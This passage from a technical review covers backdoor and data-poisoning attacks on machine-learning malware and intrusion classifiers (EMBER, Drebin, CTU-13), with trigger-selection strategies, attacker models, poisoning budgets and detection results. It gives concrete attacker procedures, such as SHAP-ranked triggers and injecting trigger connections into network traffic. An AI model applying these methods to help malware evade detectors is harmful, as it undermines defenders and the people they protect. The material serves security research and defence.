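| Support vector machine | 1% | 92.4 | 91.4 | 74.6 |
| Decision trees | 0.1% | 85.2 | 83.9 | 76.8 |
| Decision trees | 1% | 96.5 | 96.0 | 94.1 |
| Neural network | 0.1% | 54.9 | 43.3 | 6.2 |
| Neural network | 1% | 90.3 | 88.3 | 56.6 |

When spoofed apps make up 1% of the training set, the damage is small except for the neural network at the stricter limit, where results already varied widely between splits. At 10%, the damage is severe for two of the three classifiers, but the attacker would have to get that many spoofed apps into the training set.

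Getting a particular app flagged took far less poisoned data. Lan and colleagues chose TikTok as the target and added slightly different versions of its feature vector to the training data, labelled malicious. With five versions, or 0.015% of the training set, the support vector machine and the decision trees flagged the real TikTok in all ten runs at an FPR of 1%, and the neural network did so in eight. At an FPR of 0.1%, the support vector machine never flagged it, even with 1,000 versions, and the decision trees needed 500 to flag it every time. A lower FPR therefore gives better protection in some cases, but with the other two feature sets, five versions still worked in at least eight of ten runs. The test covered only one app, and the researchers altered its feature vectors rather than working copies of the app.

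For a dirty-label backdoor the attacker needs the opposite error, a malicious file labelled "benign". This is probably harder to obtain, because a harmless file is flagged if only some of the engines detect it, whereas under the EMBER rules a malicious file must go undetected by all of them. For EMBER2024 it must also go undetected on the later re-scan. Attackers have a better chance against a company that trains on first-day labels. Label spoofing therefore shows that labels are not always out of an attacker's reach, but it does not show that an outsider can easily get malware labelled benign.

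### Taking part in federated training

In federated training, several organisations build a model together without sharing their data, which suits intrusion detection because traffic records are often confidential. A server sends the current model to all participants. Each trains it on its own traffic and returns the new parameters, and the server averages them. If participant k has n_k of the n samples in total and returns parameters w_k, the next shared model is:

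w = (n_1/n) × w_1 + (n_2/n) × w_2 + …

D'Onghia and colleagues note that a federated model is open to backdoors if the user does not strictly control every participant. A malicious participant can label its own samples as it likes and can also change the parameters it returns. With 20 participants holding equal amounts of data, averaging reduces any one participant's change to a twentieth, but a participant can cancel the reduction by multiplying its change by 20. The server can limit the size of the changes it accepts, which forces the attacker to work more slowly or control more participants.

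Some attackers would have less access than this. An attacker who has infected a camera or laptop on a participant's network can generate traffic that the participant then trains on, without having access to the participant's labels or parameters. This attacker is in much the same position as one who contributes to a feed. But federated training makes the defender's work harder in both cases, because the server never sees the traffic and so cannot search it for poisoned samples.

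### Contributing to a feed

D'Onghia and colleagues identify a route into the training data besides uploads to VirusTotal. Many antivirus products send unknown files from customers' computers to the company for closer analysis, so an attacker could install the product and let it collect the poisoned files.

Companies receive more uploaded files than they can train on and may discard those that would improve the model little. D'Onghia and colleagues therefore suggest that attackers would prefer harmless files that the current product wrongly flags, because companies want to correct false positives. Such files also change the network more during training, since its initial error on them is larger. The plan fails if the company keeps the wrong label. In the researchers' tests, the latent-trigger attack still worked with harmless files that the product already classified correctly, but it needed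 slightly more poison.

There is one documented case of someone flooding such a feed. According to AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), a copy of the ATLAS case study in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. All had the same compilation time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers concluded that someone had made them from a single original with a program that automatically rewrites code. Some of the variants did not run but were still classified as that ransomware.

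An earlier write-up, *added VirusTotal case-study*, also reports that several antivirus vendors began to assign the files to the family, and concludes that the variants poisoned the data used to train models. There is good evidence that an outsider got many artificial files onto the platform and that vendors labelled them. Neither account reports measuring any model before and after training on the files, so the effect on classifiers is unknown. Neither describes a trigger, and the files were labelled malicious, whereas a backdoor that hides malware needs poisoned samples labelled benign. The case is therefore evidence that feeds can be contaminated, but it does not document a backdoor.

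MITRE ATLAS also describes an attack on a deployed malware detector from the security company Kaspersky. Researchers trained a surrogate model and altered malware until the surrogate misclassified it. Most of the altered files also got past the real product. This was evasion, because the researchers did not influence the detector's training. In the malware and traffic studies described above, researchers planted all the backdoors in models they had trained themselves. Real cases could be hard to find, because the usual performance figures do not reveal a backdoor and a company that found one might not disclose it.

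## What the attacker knows about the features and can change in a real file or flow

An outsider who can get files into a training feed has to choose the contents based on what they know about the classifier and what they can change in a working program or a real network connection.

*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) divides the attacker's knowledge into the training data, the feature set, and the learning algorithm with its trained parameters. The attacker may know each of these fully, partly or not at all, and can sometimes learn more from the classifier's outputs.

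Knowing the features is separate from being able to change them. An attacker may know that EMBER counts imported functions in 1,024 hashed slots, and even which slots matter most, but have no practical way to set those slots to chosen values. Another attacker may be able to add content to a file without knowing whether it affects the classifier's features.

### Ranking features with SHAP values

An attacker who wants to change only a few features needs the ones with the most influence on the classifier. In the malware study, Severi and colleagues found them with SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a method that divides a model's output for one file among that file's features. Positive SHAP values push the output towards "malicious" and negative values towards "benign".

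The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payoff among players according to what each contributes. Suppose a model with two features, A and B, starts from a score of 0. Knowing only A lowers the score to −1, knowing only B raises it to 0.5, and knowing both lowers it to −1.5. If A is known first, it contributes −1 and B contributes −0.5. If B is known first, it contributes 0.5 and A contributes −2. Averaged over both orders, A has a value of −1.5 and B has a value of 0.

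In general, for a file with M features:

score = φ_0 + φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_M

Here φ_0 is the starting score and each other φ is the SHAP value of one feature. The score is a logit, so 0 corresponds to a 50% probability that the file is malicious. *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (Severi, 2024) gives the example of a benign program with a score of −0.15, or a probability of about 46%. The version of its linker, the tool that assembles a program, lowered the score, while the number of sections that were both readable and executable raised it.

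To rank features for the whole dataset, the attacker adds up each feature's SHAP values over many files. The signed total shows whether the feature generally favours one class, while the total of the absolute values shows how much the model relies on it. A feature that contributes +2 in half the files and −2 in the other half has a signed total of 0 but a large absolute total.

### Why a few features are enough

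The attacker must also choose a value for each feature in the trigger. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) studies this choice on its own. Severi and colleagues used only values that occur in benign training files and built triggers in two ways.

The "independent" strategy picks the features with the largest absolute totals, then chooses a value for each one separately. It prefers values that are rare or only weakly indicate the class, because little evidence then contradicts the poisoned files. The resulting combinations are unnatural, and once the trigger includes three or four features, no file in the original training data matches it.

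In the "combined" strategy, the attacker picks the feature that most favours "benign" and a common benign value for it, discards all files without that value, and repeats the step on the rest. Every trigger built this way already exists in real benign files, and hundreds or thousands of Windows programs match even a 32-feature trigger. The poisoned files are therefore harder to tell from ordinary ones, and none of the data-cleaning methods in the study could isolate them.

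The table shows the percentage of triggered malware that the backdoored model still detected when 1% of EMBER's training set was poisoned. The independent strategy here is the version that chooses common values that lean only slightly towards either class. All figures are averages of five runs.

| Features in the trigger | Decision trees, independent | Decision trees, combined | Neural network, independent | Neural network, combined |
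|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 54.3 | not reported | not reported |
| 8 | 2.8 | 23.7 | not reported | not reported |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 36.8 | 11.1 |
| 32 | not reported | not reported | 20.4 | 5.1 |
| 64 | not reported | not reported | 11.2 | 1.8 |
| 128 | not reported | not reported | 1.7 | 0.8 |

A trigger of eight features out of 2,351 gets almost all malware past the decision trees. A likely reason is that the trees already base many decisions on these features, so the poisoned files only have to shift those decisions. The neural network needs a much larger trigger for the same effect. The study does not compare these triggers with triggers of randomly chosen features, so it does not show how much of the success comes from the ranking.

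For the neural network, the independent strategy has another weakness. A clean network often classified nearly all benign files carrying such a trigger as malicious. If antivirus products did the same, the poisoned files would enter the training set labelled malicious, and the attack would fail. With the combined strategy, the clean network's accuracy on benign files changed by only about 0.3 percentage points.

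### Five attackers with the same feature list

Severi and colleagues defined five attackers, who differ in their knowledge and in their control over features. None of them controls the labels.

- The unrestricted attacker knows the model and the training data and can change any feature.
- The transfer attacker has no access to the victim's model and computes SHAP values on a surrogate, a model trained as a stand-in.
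- The data-limited attacker has only part of the training data but uses the same kind of model as the victim.
- The black-box attacker does not know the model's design and estimates SHAP values by querying it.
- The constrained attacker can change only features, and use only values, that leave the program working.

The study reports some results as remaining accuracy (the percentage of triggered malware still detected) and others as the drop from 100%. The last column converts all the results to remaining accuracy.

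| Attacker | Victim | Trigger and poisoning rate | Figure as reported | Still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Decision trees | 8 features, 1% | 2.8% remaining | 2.8% |
| Unrestricted | Neural network | 128 features, 1% | 0.75% remaining | 0.75% |
| Transfer | Decision trees | 16 features, 1% | drop of about 82.3% | about 18% |
| Data-limited, with 20% of the data | Decision trees | 16 features, 1% | about 4 points from the full-data attack | about 4% |
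| Constrained | Decision trees | from 17 features, 1% | 55.8% remaining | 55.8% |
| Constrained and black-box | Decision trees | from 17 features, 1% | 44.6% remaining | 44.6% |
| Constrained and transfer | Decision trees | from 17 features, rate not stated | 54.5% remaining | 54.5% |
| Constrained and transfer | Neural network | from 17 features, rate not stated | 56.8% remaining | 56.8% |
| Constrained, transfer and data-limited | Decision trees | from 17 features, 1% | drop of about 10.8% | about 89% |
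| Constrained, transfer and data-limited | Decision trees | from 17 features, 4% | drop of up to about 40% | about 60% |

There is no figure for a black-box attacker who can change all features, because the researchers tested black-box access only with the 17-feature limit.

Having less data weakens the attack only slightly. With 16 features, the independent strategy left 0.02% of triggered malware detected when the attacker had the full training set, and about 4% when the attacker had a fifth of it. Losing access to the model weakens the attack more, but it still works on most malware. The limit on features weakens it more than any other single restriction, and an attacker who also has little data and must use a surrogate model achieves almost nothing at a poisoning rate of 1%.

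The figures for constrained attackers are not fully consistent. Severi and colleagues describe the black-box attacker as slightly weaker than one with access to the model, yet the black-box attack left accuracy at 44.6% and the other left it at 55.8%, where lower is better for the attacker. The 55.8% comes from the study's tests of defences, before any defence was applied, and may reflect different runs, so the comparison is too uncertain to show how much less effective black-box access makes the attack. Severi and colleagues also say that a constrained attacker who poisons 2% of the training set does about as well as an unrestricted one who poisons 1%.

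Every attacker in the table knows the feature set, meaning which numbers the company computes from each file. This includes the black-box attacker, who doesn't know the model's design or parameters. The method also queries the model with altered feature vectors, but a deployed product accepts files, so an outsider would need a way to submit vectors directly or would have to use a surrogate model. Severi and colleagues name the known feature set as a limitation, and defend the assumption partly by arguing that the structure of program files suggests natural features.

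### From a vector to a working Windows program

Changing a number in a feature vector is easy, but changing the program so that feature-extraction software produces that number can be difficult or impossible. Researchers call this the gap between feature space and problem space. A backdoor attacker has to deal with this gap in both benign files and malware, adding the trigger without making the benign files malicious or stopping the malware from working.

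Most of EMBER's features are hashed. Finding file content that produces a chosen set of hashed counts is extremely hard, so Severi and colleagues discarded these features, which left 35. Many of the 35 depend on each other. For example, adding a writable section to a program raises both the number of writable sections and the total number of sections, so a trigger could demand two values that no file can have together. The researchers therefore removed any feature that changes when more than one other feature changes, and kept 17.

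Some trigger values still do not work for every file. A trigger may specify a file size smaller than the program's, or fewer web addresses than the program contains. The attacker can either restrict the trigger to values that most files can reach or discard the files that do not fit. For Windows programs, the researchers chose to discard files because many were available.

They tested the result on 100 benign and 100 malicious programs, trying to add one trigger designed for the decision trees and another for the neural network. They then ran the altered programs for up to 120 seconds each in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records behaviour. They succeeded in adding the decision-tree trigger to 75 of the benign programs, all of which the sandbox still classified as benign. In more than 90% of the failures, the program was already too large for the trigger.

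The malware fared worse. The sandbox recognised 93 of the 100 malicious programs as malicious before the alteration, 47 after it with the decision-tree trigger, and 44 with the neural-network trigger. Of the programs that accepted a trigger, 61–66% kept their malicious behaviour.

These losses come on top of the ones in the attackers' table. If 47% of an attacker's programs can carry the trigger and still work, and 55% of triggered malware gets past the classifier, only about 26% of the original programs would both work and evade detection. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different experiments and may not be independent. Severi and colleagues also point out that a more capable attacker could write programs to fit the trigger instead of using existing malware.

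The study also checked whether the benign files would keep their labels. Two signature-based antivirus products, from ESET and Norton, flagged none of them. This supports the clean-label assumption, but EMBER labels a file benign only if no product on VirusTotal flags it.

### PDF documents and Android apps

For PDF documents, Severi and colleagues used an existing editing tool and computed a new feature vector after each change, so that the vector reflected side effects such as a different file size. Bugs in the tool reduced the usable features from 35 to 30 and ruled out documents that it did not alter correctly. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, the classifier still detected an average of 21.1% of malicious documents containing the trigger. Results varied widely at lower poisoning rates, probably because the dataset is small and few documents were available for poisoning.

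For Android, the researchers allowed changes only to the app's manifest. The attacker could add requests for permissions and hardware but could not remove anything, since removing a request might break the app. They restricted the trigger rather than leave out apps, the opposite of their choice for Windows.

SHAP values were also hard to compute for Drebin because it has a huge number of features, most of them absent from any given app. The researchers selected 991 features, trained a decision-tree surrogate on them and used it to design a 30-feature trigger. They then attacked a linear support vector machine trained on all the features. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the support vector machine still detected 42.9% of triggered malware on average, while its accuracy on ordinary apps fell by no more than 0.03%.

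Attackers who can insert code into apps, as Yang and colleagues did, have more features to choose from than the manifest offers.

### Changing a summary of many connections

A program or app has its own feature vector, so an attacker who alters the file can compute the new vector straight away. Network classifiers often combine many connections into one data point, such as the 30-second groups in the network study by Severi and colleagues.

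The attacker can add connections but cannot remove or change existing ones. If the laptop opens 12 connections to port 80 within one window, the attacker can raise the count to 20 by adding eight, but cannot lower it below 12. Sums of bytes and packets can only grow, as can maximums, while minimums can only fall. The added connections must also be plausible, with ports that match their protocols and packet lengths within the usual limits.

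The attacker controls one or a few machines on the monitored network and designs the trigger in five phases:

1. Rank the features by importance and select eight.
2. Choose an ideal value for each, high enough to reach by adding traffic. The researchers used the 95th percentile of the values in malicious data points.
3. Find the real malicious data point that comes closest to these values.
4. Find an unbroken run of connections in the log that produces approximately that data point. This run is the trigger.
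5. Make the same connections during ordinary activity, so that the trigger enters benign training data, and later repeat them alongside malicious traffic.

The first three phases take place in feature space, and the fourth returns to real traffic. Using consecutive recorded connections preserves their order and timing, which would be hard to reconstruct from the summary statistics.

The trigger in this basic form consists of connections taken from malicious traffic. The attack relies on analysts still labelling the data points that contain these connections "benign". They may do so if they label traffic using a list of infected machines that omits the attacker's. This is less certain if they inspect the connections themselves or later discover that the attacker controls the machine.

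### Full, reduced and generated triggers

Severi and colleagues call the complete run of connections the full trigger. A reduced trigger leaves out connections that do not contribute to the selected features, such as those on other ports.

A generated trigger keeps the log fields that determine the selected features but replaces the others with values typical of benign traffic. The researchers generated these values with a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of some variables depend on others. If the selected features require TCP and port 80, the model first draws a suitable service and connection state from the attacker's own data. It then draws the number of packets and, given that number, the number of bytes.

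The table gives the ASR on the CTU-13 botnet data, counting only samples that a clean model classifies correctly. The figures for decision trees hold when at least 0.5% of the data points are poisoned. The study does not state an exact poisoning rate for the neural network figures.

| Trigger | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Full | over 80% | about 70% |
| Reduced | over 80% | about 40% |
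| Generated | over 80% | over 70% |

Against the decision trees, the attack reached up to 70% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and the best ranking method reached 95% at 1%. Results varied considerably between runs, partly because the triggers differed in size, and triggers with more connections tended to work better. Generated triggers were consistently smaller than the other two kinds without losing effectiveness. On ordinary traffic, the F1 score changed by less than 0.037 on average.

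The researchers also tested whether an anomaly detector could spot the poisoned data points. They trained an Isolation Forest on 10% of the training data, all of it clean, and measured how well it ranked poisoned points above clean ones. It scored between 0.045 and 0.099, where a perfect detector would score 1 and random guessing would score about 0.01 if 1% of the points were poisoned. The detector did better than chance, but not well enough to be useful.

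Some connections in a generated trigger may be impossible to carry out, because the model draws plausible field values but TCP has strict rules about the order of messages. Severi and colleagues suggest checking each connection against a formal model of TCP, but they did not do this. Connections that belong together can also fall into different windows and so end up in different data points. The experiments used recorded traffic, so they do not show how often such problems would spoil an attack on a live network.

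### Querying the model or using a surrogate

An attacker may need many queries to compute SHAP values for a network classifier. Each query can cost money and increases the risk of discovery. Severi and colleagues therefore tested feature rankings that need no access to the victim's model. They trained a single decision tree on the attacker's small dataset and ranked features by how well each feature separated malicious from benign traffic, using either entropy (information gain) or Gini impurity as the measure.

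On the CTU-13 data, the entropy ranking worked best on average against both kinds of victim. SHAP, which used direct access to the victim, did no better on average than the surrogate, although it worked well in some other tasks. Randomly chosen features sometimes produced a good trigger but did worse overall than any of the ranking methods.

Keeping the model secret or limiting queries would therefore do little to stop this attack. The attacker still had to know which statistics the classifier uses, and also had labelled traffic from the same network as the victim's training data. Someone without such traffic would need to train the surrogate on traffic from a different network, where other features might be important.

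The results followed a similar pattern on other tasks, including a second botnet dataset and two application-recognition tasks in which the attacker wanted video traffic to pass as file transfer or chat.

### Triggers made of packets

The network study designs triggers as lines in a connection log. *PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025) instead inserts packets into the captured traffic from which software later computes the features. The attacker controls one device, supplies only benign traffic and does not know the model's design. The defender obtains malicious training traffic from trusted sources.

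In Chathoth and Lee's attack, the trigger is a short burst of extra packets that resemble the device's real ones. The classifier uses statistics such as average packet size and timing for each sender, so the burst shifts several features at once. Chathoth and Lee designed the packets to avoid warnings in Wireshark, a common program for inspecting traffic.

Chathoth and Lee tested the attack on neural networks with 115 features computed by Kitsune, an intrusion-detection system. One dataset came from an industrial control system and the other from nine internet-connected devices. When 2% of the training data came from the poisoned capture, the attack success rate for individual attack types in the industrial system was 78–98%. For the connected devices, it was 92–98% for three kinds of attack but only 39% for the Mirai botnet. They suggest the Mirai rate was low because each device contributed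 too few packets to the data. Shortening the delay between trigger packets improved the result.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those of the network study because Chathoth and Lee count all triggered samples, including any that a clean model would have missed. They also give no figure for a clean model on triggered attack traffic. The additional packets dilute the attack traffic's statistics, so some of the success could be ordinary evasion that needs no poisoning.

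The attacker is assumed to know the feature list, but the method makes little use of it. It does not rank the features or set a target value for any of them. The researchers trained separate classifiers on the timing features, the packet-size features, the connection features and all 115 together, and attacked each with a three-packet trigger. The ASR was high in every case and highest for packet size. This suggests that a packet-level attacker may not need to know exactly which statistics the defender uses. However, all four feature sets came from the same extractor, and the test covered only one kind of attack traffic.

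### Secret features and features that change

The malware and network studies did not test an attacker with the wrong feature list. A company's own list may differ from EMBER's, and an outsider cannot read it from the finished product. Some classifiers have no fixed list to hide, including the networks that D'Onghia and colleagues attacked.

The closest evidence comes from a test in the network study that replaced the 30-second statistics with features learned by an auto-encoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs them. The classifier took the compressed version as its input. The auto-encoder needed inputs of a fixed size, so each data point covered 100 consecutive connections. The researchers had to use 50 trigger connections per data point because smaller triggers worked poorly.

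| Poisoning rate | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with learned features | 1.3% | 6.6% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 40.6% | 63.4% |

With ordinary statistics, the full trigger had reached about 70% against the same kind of neural network. Severi and colleagues expected the auto-encoder to weaken the attack because it is trained to reconstruct the traffic, not to separate the classes. The test changed both the features and the grouping of connections, so it does not show how much each contributed, or what happens when the attacker designs a trigger for one feature set and the defender uses another. But the choice of representation clearly can make the attack much harder.

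A trigger can also weaken if the company changes its feature set between retrainings. Suppose an attacker uploads benign programs with an eight-feature trigger, and the company then drops three of those features. A model retrained from scratch would use only the other five. In the EMBER experiments, going from eight trigger features to four raised the share of triggered malware still detected from 2.8% to 40.3%. The attacker had designed that smaller trigger deliberately, so a remnant left by chance might be less effective at evading detection.

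New features could weaken the trigger by giving the classifier evidence of malice that outweighs it, or strengthen it by recording its side effects. If the company keeps old files and recomputes their vectors, the poisoned programs remain in the training set and may influence the new model too. Researchers could test this by extracting both the EMBER and EMBER2024 feature sets from the same altered files. None of the experiments described here tested whether a trigger still works after such a change.

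## The poisoning budget: how much training data the attacker supplies

After choosing a trigger, an attacker must also decide how many training files to put it in. Researchers state this poisoning budget as a number of files, a share of the whole training set, or a share of the benign class, the only class that a clean-label attacker poisons. For EMBER's 600,000 labelled training programs, half of them benign, the three measures convert as follows.

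| Poisoned programs | Share of the training set | Share of the benign class |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 1% | 2% |
| 300 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 30 | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| 6 | 0.001% | 0.002% |
| 1 | 0.00017% | 0.00033% |

The lowest rates have been used in experiments, such as 0.001% in a 2026 study of network-flow classifiers. Papers calculate the rate from different totals. Severi and colleagues' 2020 malware study used the whole training set, so its 1% is 6,000 programs. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) used only the benign class, so its 0.01% is 30 programs rather than the 60 it would be for the whole set. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* gives a rate of 1% but doesn't say which total it used. Its training set has 120,000 programs, half of them benign, so 1% could mean 1,200 poisoned programs if it used the whole set or 600 if it used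 the benign class.

At high poisoning rates, it also matters whether the poisoned files replace existing ones or are added to them. If an attacker adds 180,000 files to EMBER's 600,000, they equal 30% of the original set but 23% of the enlarged one. When a company updates an existing model, the rate may cover only the files in the update, not those used in earlier training.

### What a percentage means for a real feed

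To poison 1% of the training data at a company that trains on 100 million files, an attacker would have to supply a million files. The 30 programs that Tian and colleagues used against EMBER would be 0.00003% of that data.

It is unclear which of these figures an attacker would need, because none of the experiments described here holds the attack fixed while enlarging the training set to millions of files. The answer probably depends on the trigger. If the trigger's values also occur in ordinary malware, a larger training set contains more malware that contradicts the poisoned files, so the attacker has to supply more of them as the set grows. A fixed number may still be enough if the values are rare elsewhere.

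The attacker's effort also depends on how many prepared files need to reach the training set. Tian and colleagues tried to put a trigger into 100 benign programs, and 88 still worked. If 88% of an attacker's files are usable and the company trains on one upload in ten, the attacker has to prepare about 340 files and upload the 300 that work to get 30 into the training set. Getting 6,000 in would require preparing about 68,000. Uploading takes little effort, but many similar files may attract attention, as they did in the case McAfee's researchers noticed.

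### How poisoned files move the boundary

The budget also depends on how strongly each poisoned file affects the model. The effect is easiest to see in logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up one weight for each feature present in a file and converts the total into a probability p that the file is malicious. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. For a yes-or-no feature j with weight w_j, each file that has the feature changes the weight by:

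- −η × p if the file is benign
- +η × (1 − p) if the file is malicious

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Files without the feature leave w_j alone.

Suppose an attacker poisons 100 benign files that the model already classifies as harmless, with p = 0.02. Together they lower the weight of each trigger feature by 100 × 0.02 × η, or 2η. If the model had misclassified them as malicious, with p = 0.85, they would lower it by 85η. The attacker would need 4,250 files of the first kind to match 100 of the second in this first round of adjustments. The effect shrinks as training continues, because p falls once the model begins to learn the trigger.

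An attacker who supplies few files can also compensate by using more trigger features or rarer trigger values. A trigger with 16 features lowers the score of triggered malware through 16 weights instead of four. Rare values help because little malware in the training set has them. If some malware does have them, lowering their weights makes the model less certain that those files are malware, so 1 − p grows and training on those files pushes the weights back up.

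Neural networks and the decision trees used for EMBER are more complicated, but files with larger errors also influence their training more. Tian and colleagues make the same argument with a diagram of two classes. They add that even unusual benign files have little effect if the trigger lies in a crowded region, where the model must still classify many other files correctly.

### Thirty well-chosen files

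To find unusual benign files, Tian and colleagues split the benign programs into 100 groups and scored each group with a model trained without it. They then gave each program a p-value (distinct from the probability p above), which is the share of benign programs that are at least as atypical of the class. The attacker poisons only programs with a p-value below 0.01, roughly the least typical 1% of the class. On EMBER that leaves about 3,000 candidates, so choosing only the least typical files also limits how many the attacker can poison.

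They chose trigger features whose values mostly fall within one narrow range, then picked a rare value from the emptiest part of the remaining range. The value had to occur in at least one real benign program.

The table compares this trigger with the 2020 malware study's combined trigger and its independent trigger made of common values. It also compares selecting the least typical benign files with selecting those closest to a chosen malicious file, as Shapira and colleagues did. The victim is a neural network trained on EMBER. The attacker knows the model and the data and can change any feature. The figures are percentages of triggered malware still detected, averaged over five runs.

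| Trigger | Benign files poisoned | 30 files, 4 features | 300 files, 4 features | 30 files, 16 features | 300 files, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined | Closest to one malicious file | 74.9 | 64.6 | 28.7 | 30.1 |
| Combined | Least typical | 55.4 | 24.0 | 21.7 | 8.7 |
| Independent | Closest to one malicious file | 90.3 | 73.7 | 48.5 | 4.9 |
| Independent | Least typical | 60.4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 1.2 |
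| Rare values | Closest to one malicious file | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Rare values | Least typical | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With the independent trigger, the attacker can compensate for a smaller budget by choosing atypical files or rare values. Thirty atypical files with 16 features did about as well as 300 typical files. With rare values, 30 files and four features were enough, so the budget hardly mattered.

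The combined trigger's results should be interpreted separately because much of its success was ordinary evasion. Without poisoning, the network detected only 43.9% of malware carrying the four-feature version and 19.3% of malware carrying the 16-feature version. Retraining on 30 poisoned files improved detection.

On Android apps, the attacker could also trade poisoned files against trigger features, but needed more of both. Drebin's binary features leave fewer empty regions to exploit. When the attacker used rare features and poisoned the least typical apps, the classifier detected only 1.4% of triggered malware with 1,000 poisoned apps and a four-feature trigger, and 1.7% with 100 poisoned apps and a 16-feature trigger.

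Adding more poisoned programs can weaken an attack. Tian and colleagues varied the number of poisoned programs from one to 10,000, as well as how typical they were. When the programs were typical of the benign class, adding more tended to make the backdoor less effective. They suggest that the model can already classify such files by their other features and so gives the trigger less weight. The decline was much smaller with atypical programs. In the EMBER network, a single poisoned program was enough to reduce detection of triggered malware to 0%.

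That result depends heavily on the kind of model. Tian and colleagues rescaled each EMBER feature to a standard deviation of 1 before training the network. A value far outside the usual range becomes a very large number after rescaling, which probably gives one file enormous influence. A decision tree only checks whether a value is above or below a threshold, so an extreme value has no more effect than any other on the same side. An attack designed on a neural network was relatively ineffective against decision trees, even with up to 6,000 poisoned programs. The rare-value trigger also lost its advantage over the other triggers, although choosing atypical files still helped.

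Limiting the attacker to features that can be changed in real programs made less difference. With 16 such features and 30 programs from EMBER's test set, the neural network still detected only 0.018% of triggered malware.

To test whether empty regions were the cause, the researchers merged rare feature values with more common ones and retrained the network. Small numbers of poisoned files no longer produced a backdoor, and the attacker needed more than 2,000 to bring detection below about 41%. This supports their explanation, because the attacker knew about the merging and had designed the trigger for the merged data.

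### Rare values are effective but easy to find

Rare values may also make the poisoned files stand out. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* measures both effects by changing only how the attacker picks the values and which benign files receive them. The trigger features, the model type and the 1% poisoning rate stay fixed.

The researchers trained decision-tree classifiers on a fifth of the labelled training data from EMBER's 2018 edition (120,000 programs) and a fifth of that for 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024 (208,000 programs). The attacker could change 17 features in the first dataset and 19 in the second, chosen because changing them should leave a program working. However, the researchers altered only feature vectors, not the programs themselves.

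The attacker chose benign files either at random or by their similarity to malware. The second method comes from *Not All Benignware Are Alike* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which compares files by their feature values, by the distribution of those values, or by how much each feature contributes to the model's decision. The experiments used the distribution-based measure.

The table shows averages over three runs. "Caught" is the percentage of malware-like poisoned files that the anomaly detector Isolation Forest flagged for removal.

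| How the attacker chooses values | 2018: ASR, random files | 2018: ASR, malware-like files | 2018: caught | 2024: ASR, random files | 2024: ASR, malware-like files | 2024: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 77.7 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 15.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Common values that lean to neither class | 69.7 | 98.9 | 99.7 | 15.4 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Values that lean towards benign | 74.8 | 88.7 | 98.6 | 17.4 | 93.4 | 99.0 |
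| The same, within a set frequency range | 60.7 | 95.4 | 90.3 | 15.5 | 95.8 | 78.9 |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 45.6 | 93.7 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 92.7 | 29.1 |
| Neutral values that occur together | 28.8 | 79.3 | 1.1 | 11.4 | 98.9 | 10.3 |
| Combined trigger from the 2020 study | 46.9 | 86.9 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 72.3 | 2.6 |
| Values of a representative benign program | 5.8 | 42.7 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 67.2 | 0.0 |

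With randomly chosen files, the rarest values reached an ASR of about 78% on the 2018 data but only 16% on the 2024 data. With malware-like files, they reached 98% and 99% respectively. A study that poisoned random files in EMBER2024 could conclude that decision trees largely withstand a 1% attack, even though the same attacker could almost completely defeat them by poisoning malware-like files instead. The clean models were probably more confident about random benign files in the newer data, leaving little error that learning the trigger could reduce, but the experiments did not test this.

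The three strategies with the highest success rates on random files in the 2018 data also produced the files that were easiest to detect. Isolation Forest caught nearly all of them, even when the individual values were common, because common values can still form unnatural combinations. Values that occur together in real programs are much harder to detect, and on the 2024 data their attack success rate was 98.9%, compared with 99.1% for the rarest values.

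Some of the differences may be due to chance. In the 2018 data, the standard deviation was 14.5 percentage points for the rarest values with random files and 18.9 for neutral values that occur together with malware-like files. Three runs are too few to rank strategies with similar results.

A defender who removes suspicious files before training reduces the attacker's budget. If the attacker supplies N poisoned files and the detector catches a share r, the model trains on N × (1 − r) poisoned files. If the study's 1% means 1,200 files in the 2018 data, and those files are malware-like, none would remain when they carry the rarest values, about three when they carry common neutral values, and about 1,120 when they carry 95th-percentile values. The ASR figures in the table come from models trained on all the poisoned files, so they overstate what the first two strategies would achieve against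 a defender who runs this check.

The result also depends on the detector. A clustering method caught 64–77% of the poisoned files with the rarest or common neutral values, and 27–44% of those with 95th-percentile values or neutral values that occur together. A method that looks for a direction shared by the poisoned vectors caught 59–98% of the first group and 1–10% of the second. All three detectors examined only 32 selected features, which helps a defender who has selected the right ones.

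The number of poisoned files may also affect detection. Isolation Forest did not stop the attack by Tian and colleagues, which also used rare values but poisoned only 30 programs. This shows that rare values are not always easy to find, but the smaller number may not be the reason, because the two tests used different models and settings.

### Making harmless files look malicious

Selecting malware-like files requires the attacker to know how the classifier represents files, and the supply of suitable ones is limited. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by altering ordinary benign programs until the classifier labels them malicious, the reverse of an evasion attack.

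The victim is a neural network that takes a program's raw bytes as input. A company regularly updates it with new files. The attacker does not know the network's design or parameters but can submit programs to the current version and see their scores. A search procedure tries extra bytes in parts of the file that should not affect how the program runs, and keeps those that raise the score. The attacker then adds a separate 96-byte trigger and submits the program as an ordinary benign file. During the update, the model's large error on the altered program strengthens the trigger's effect.

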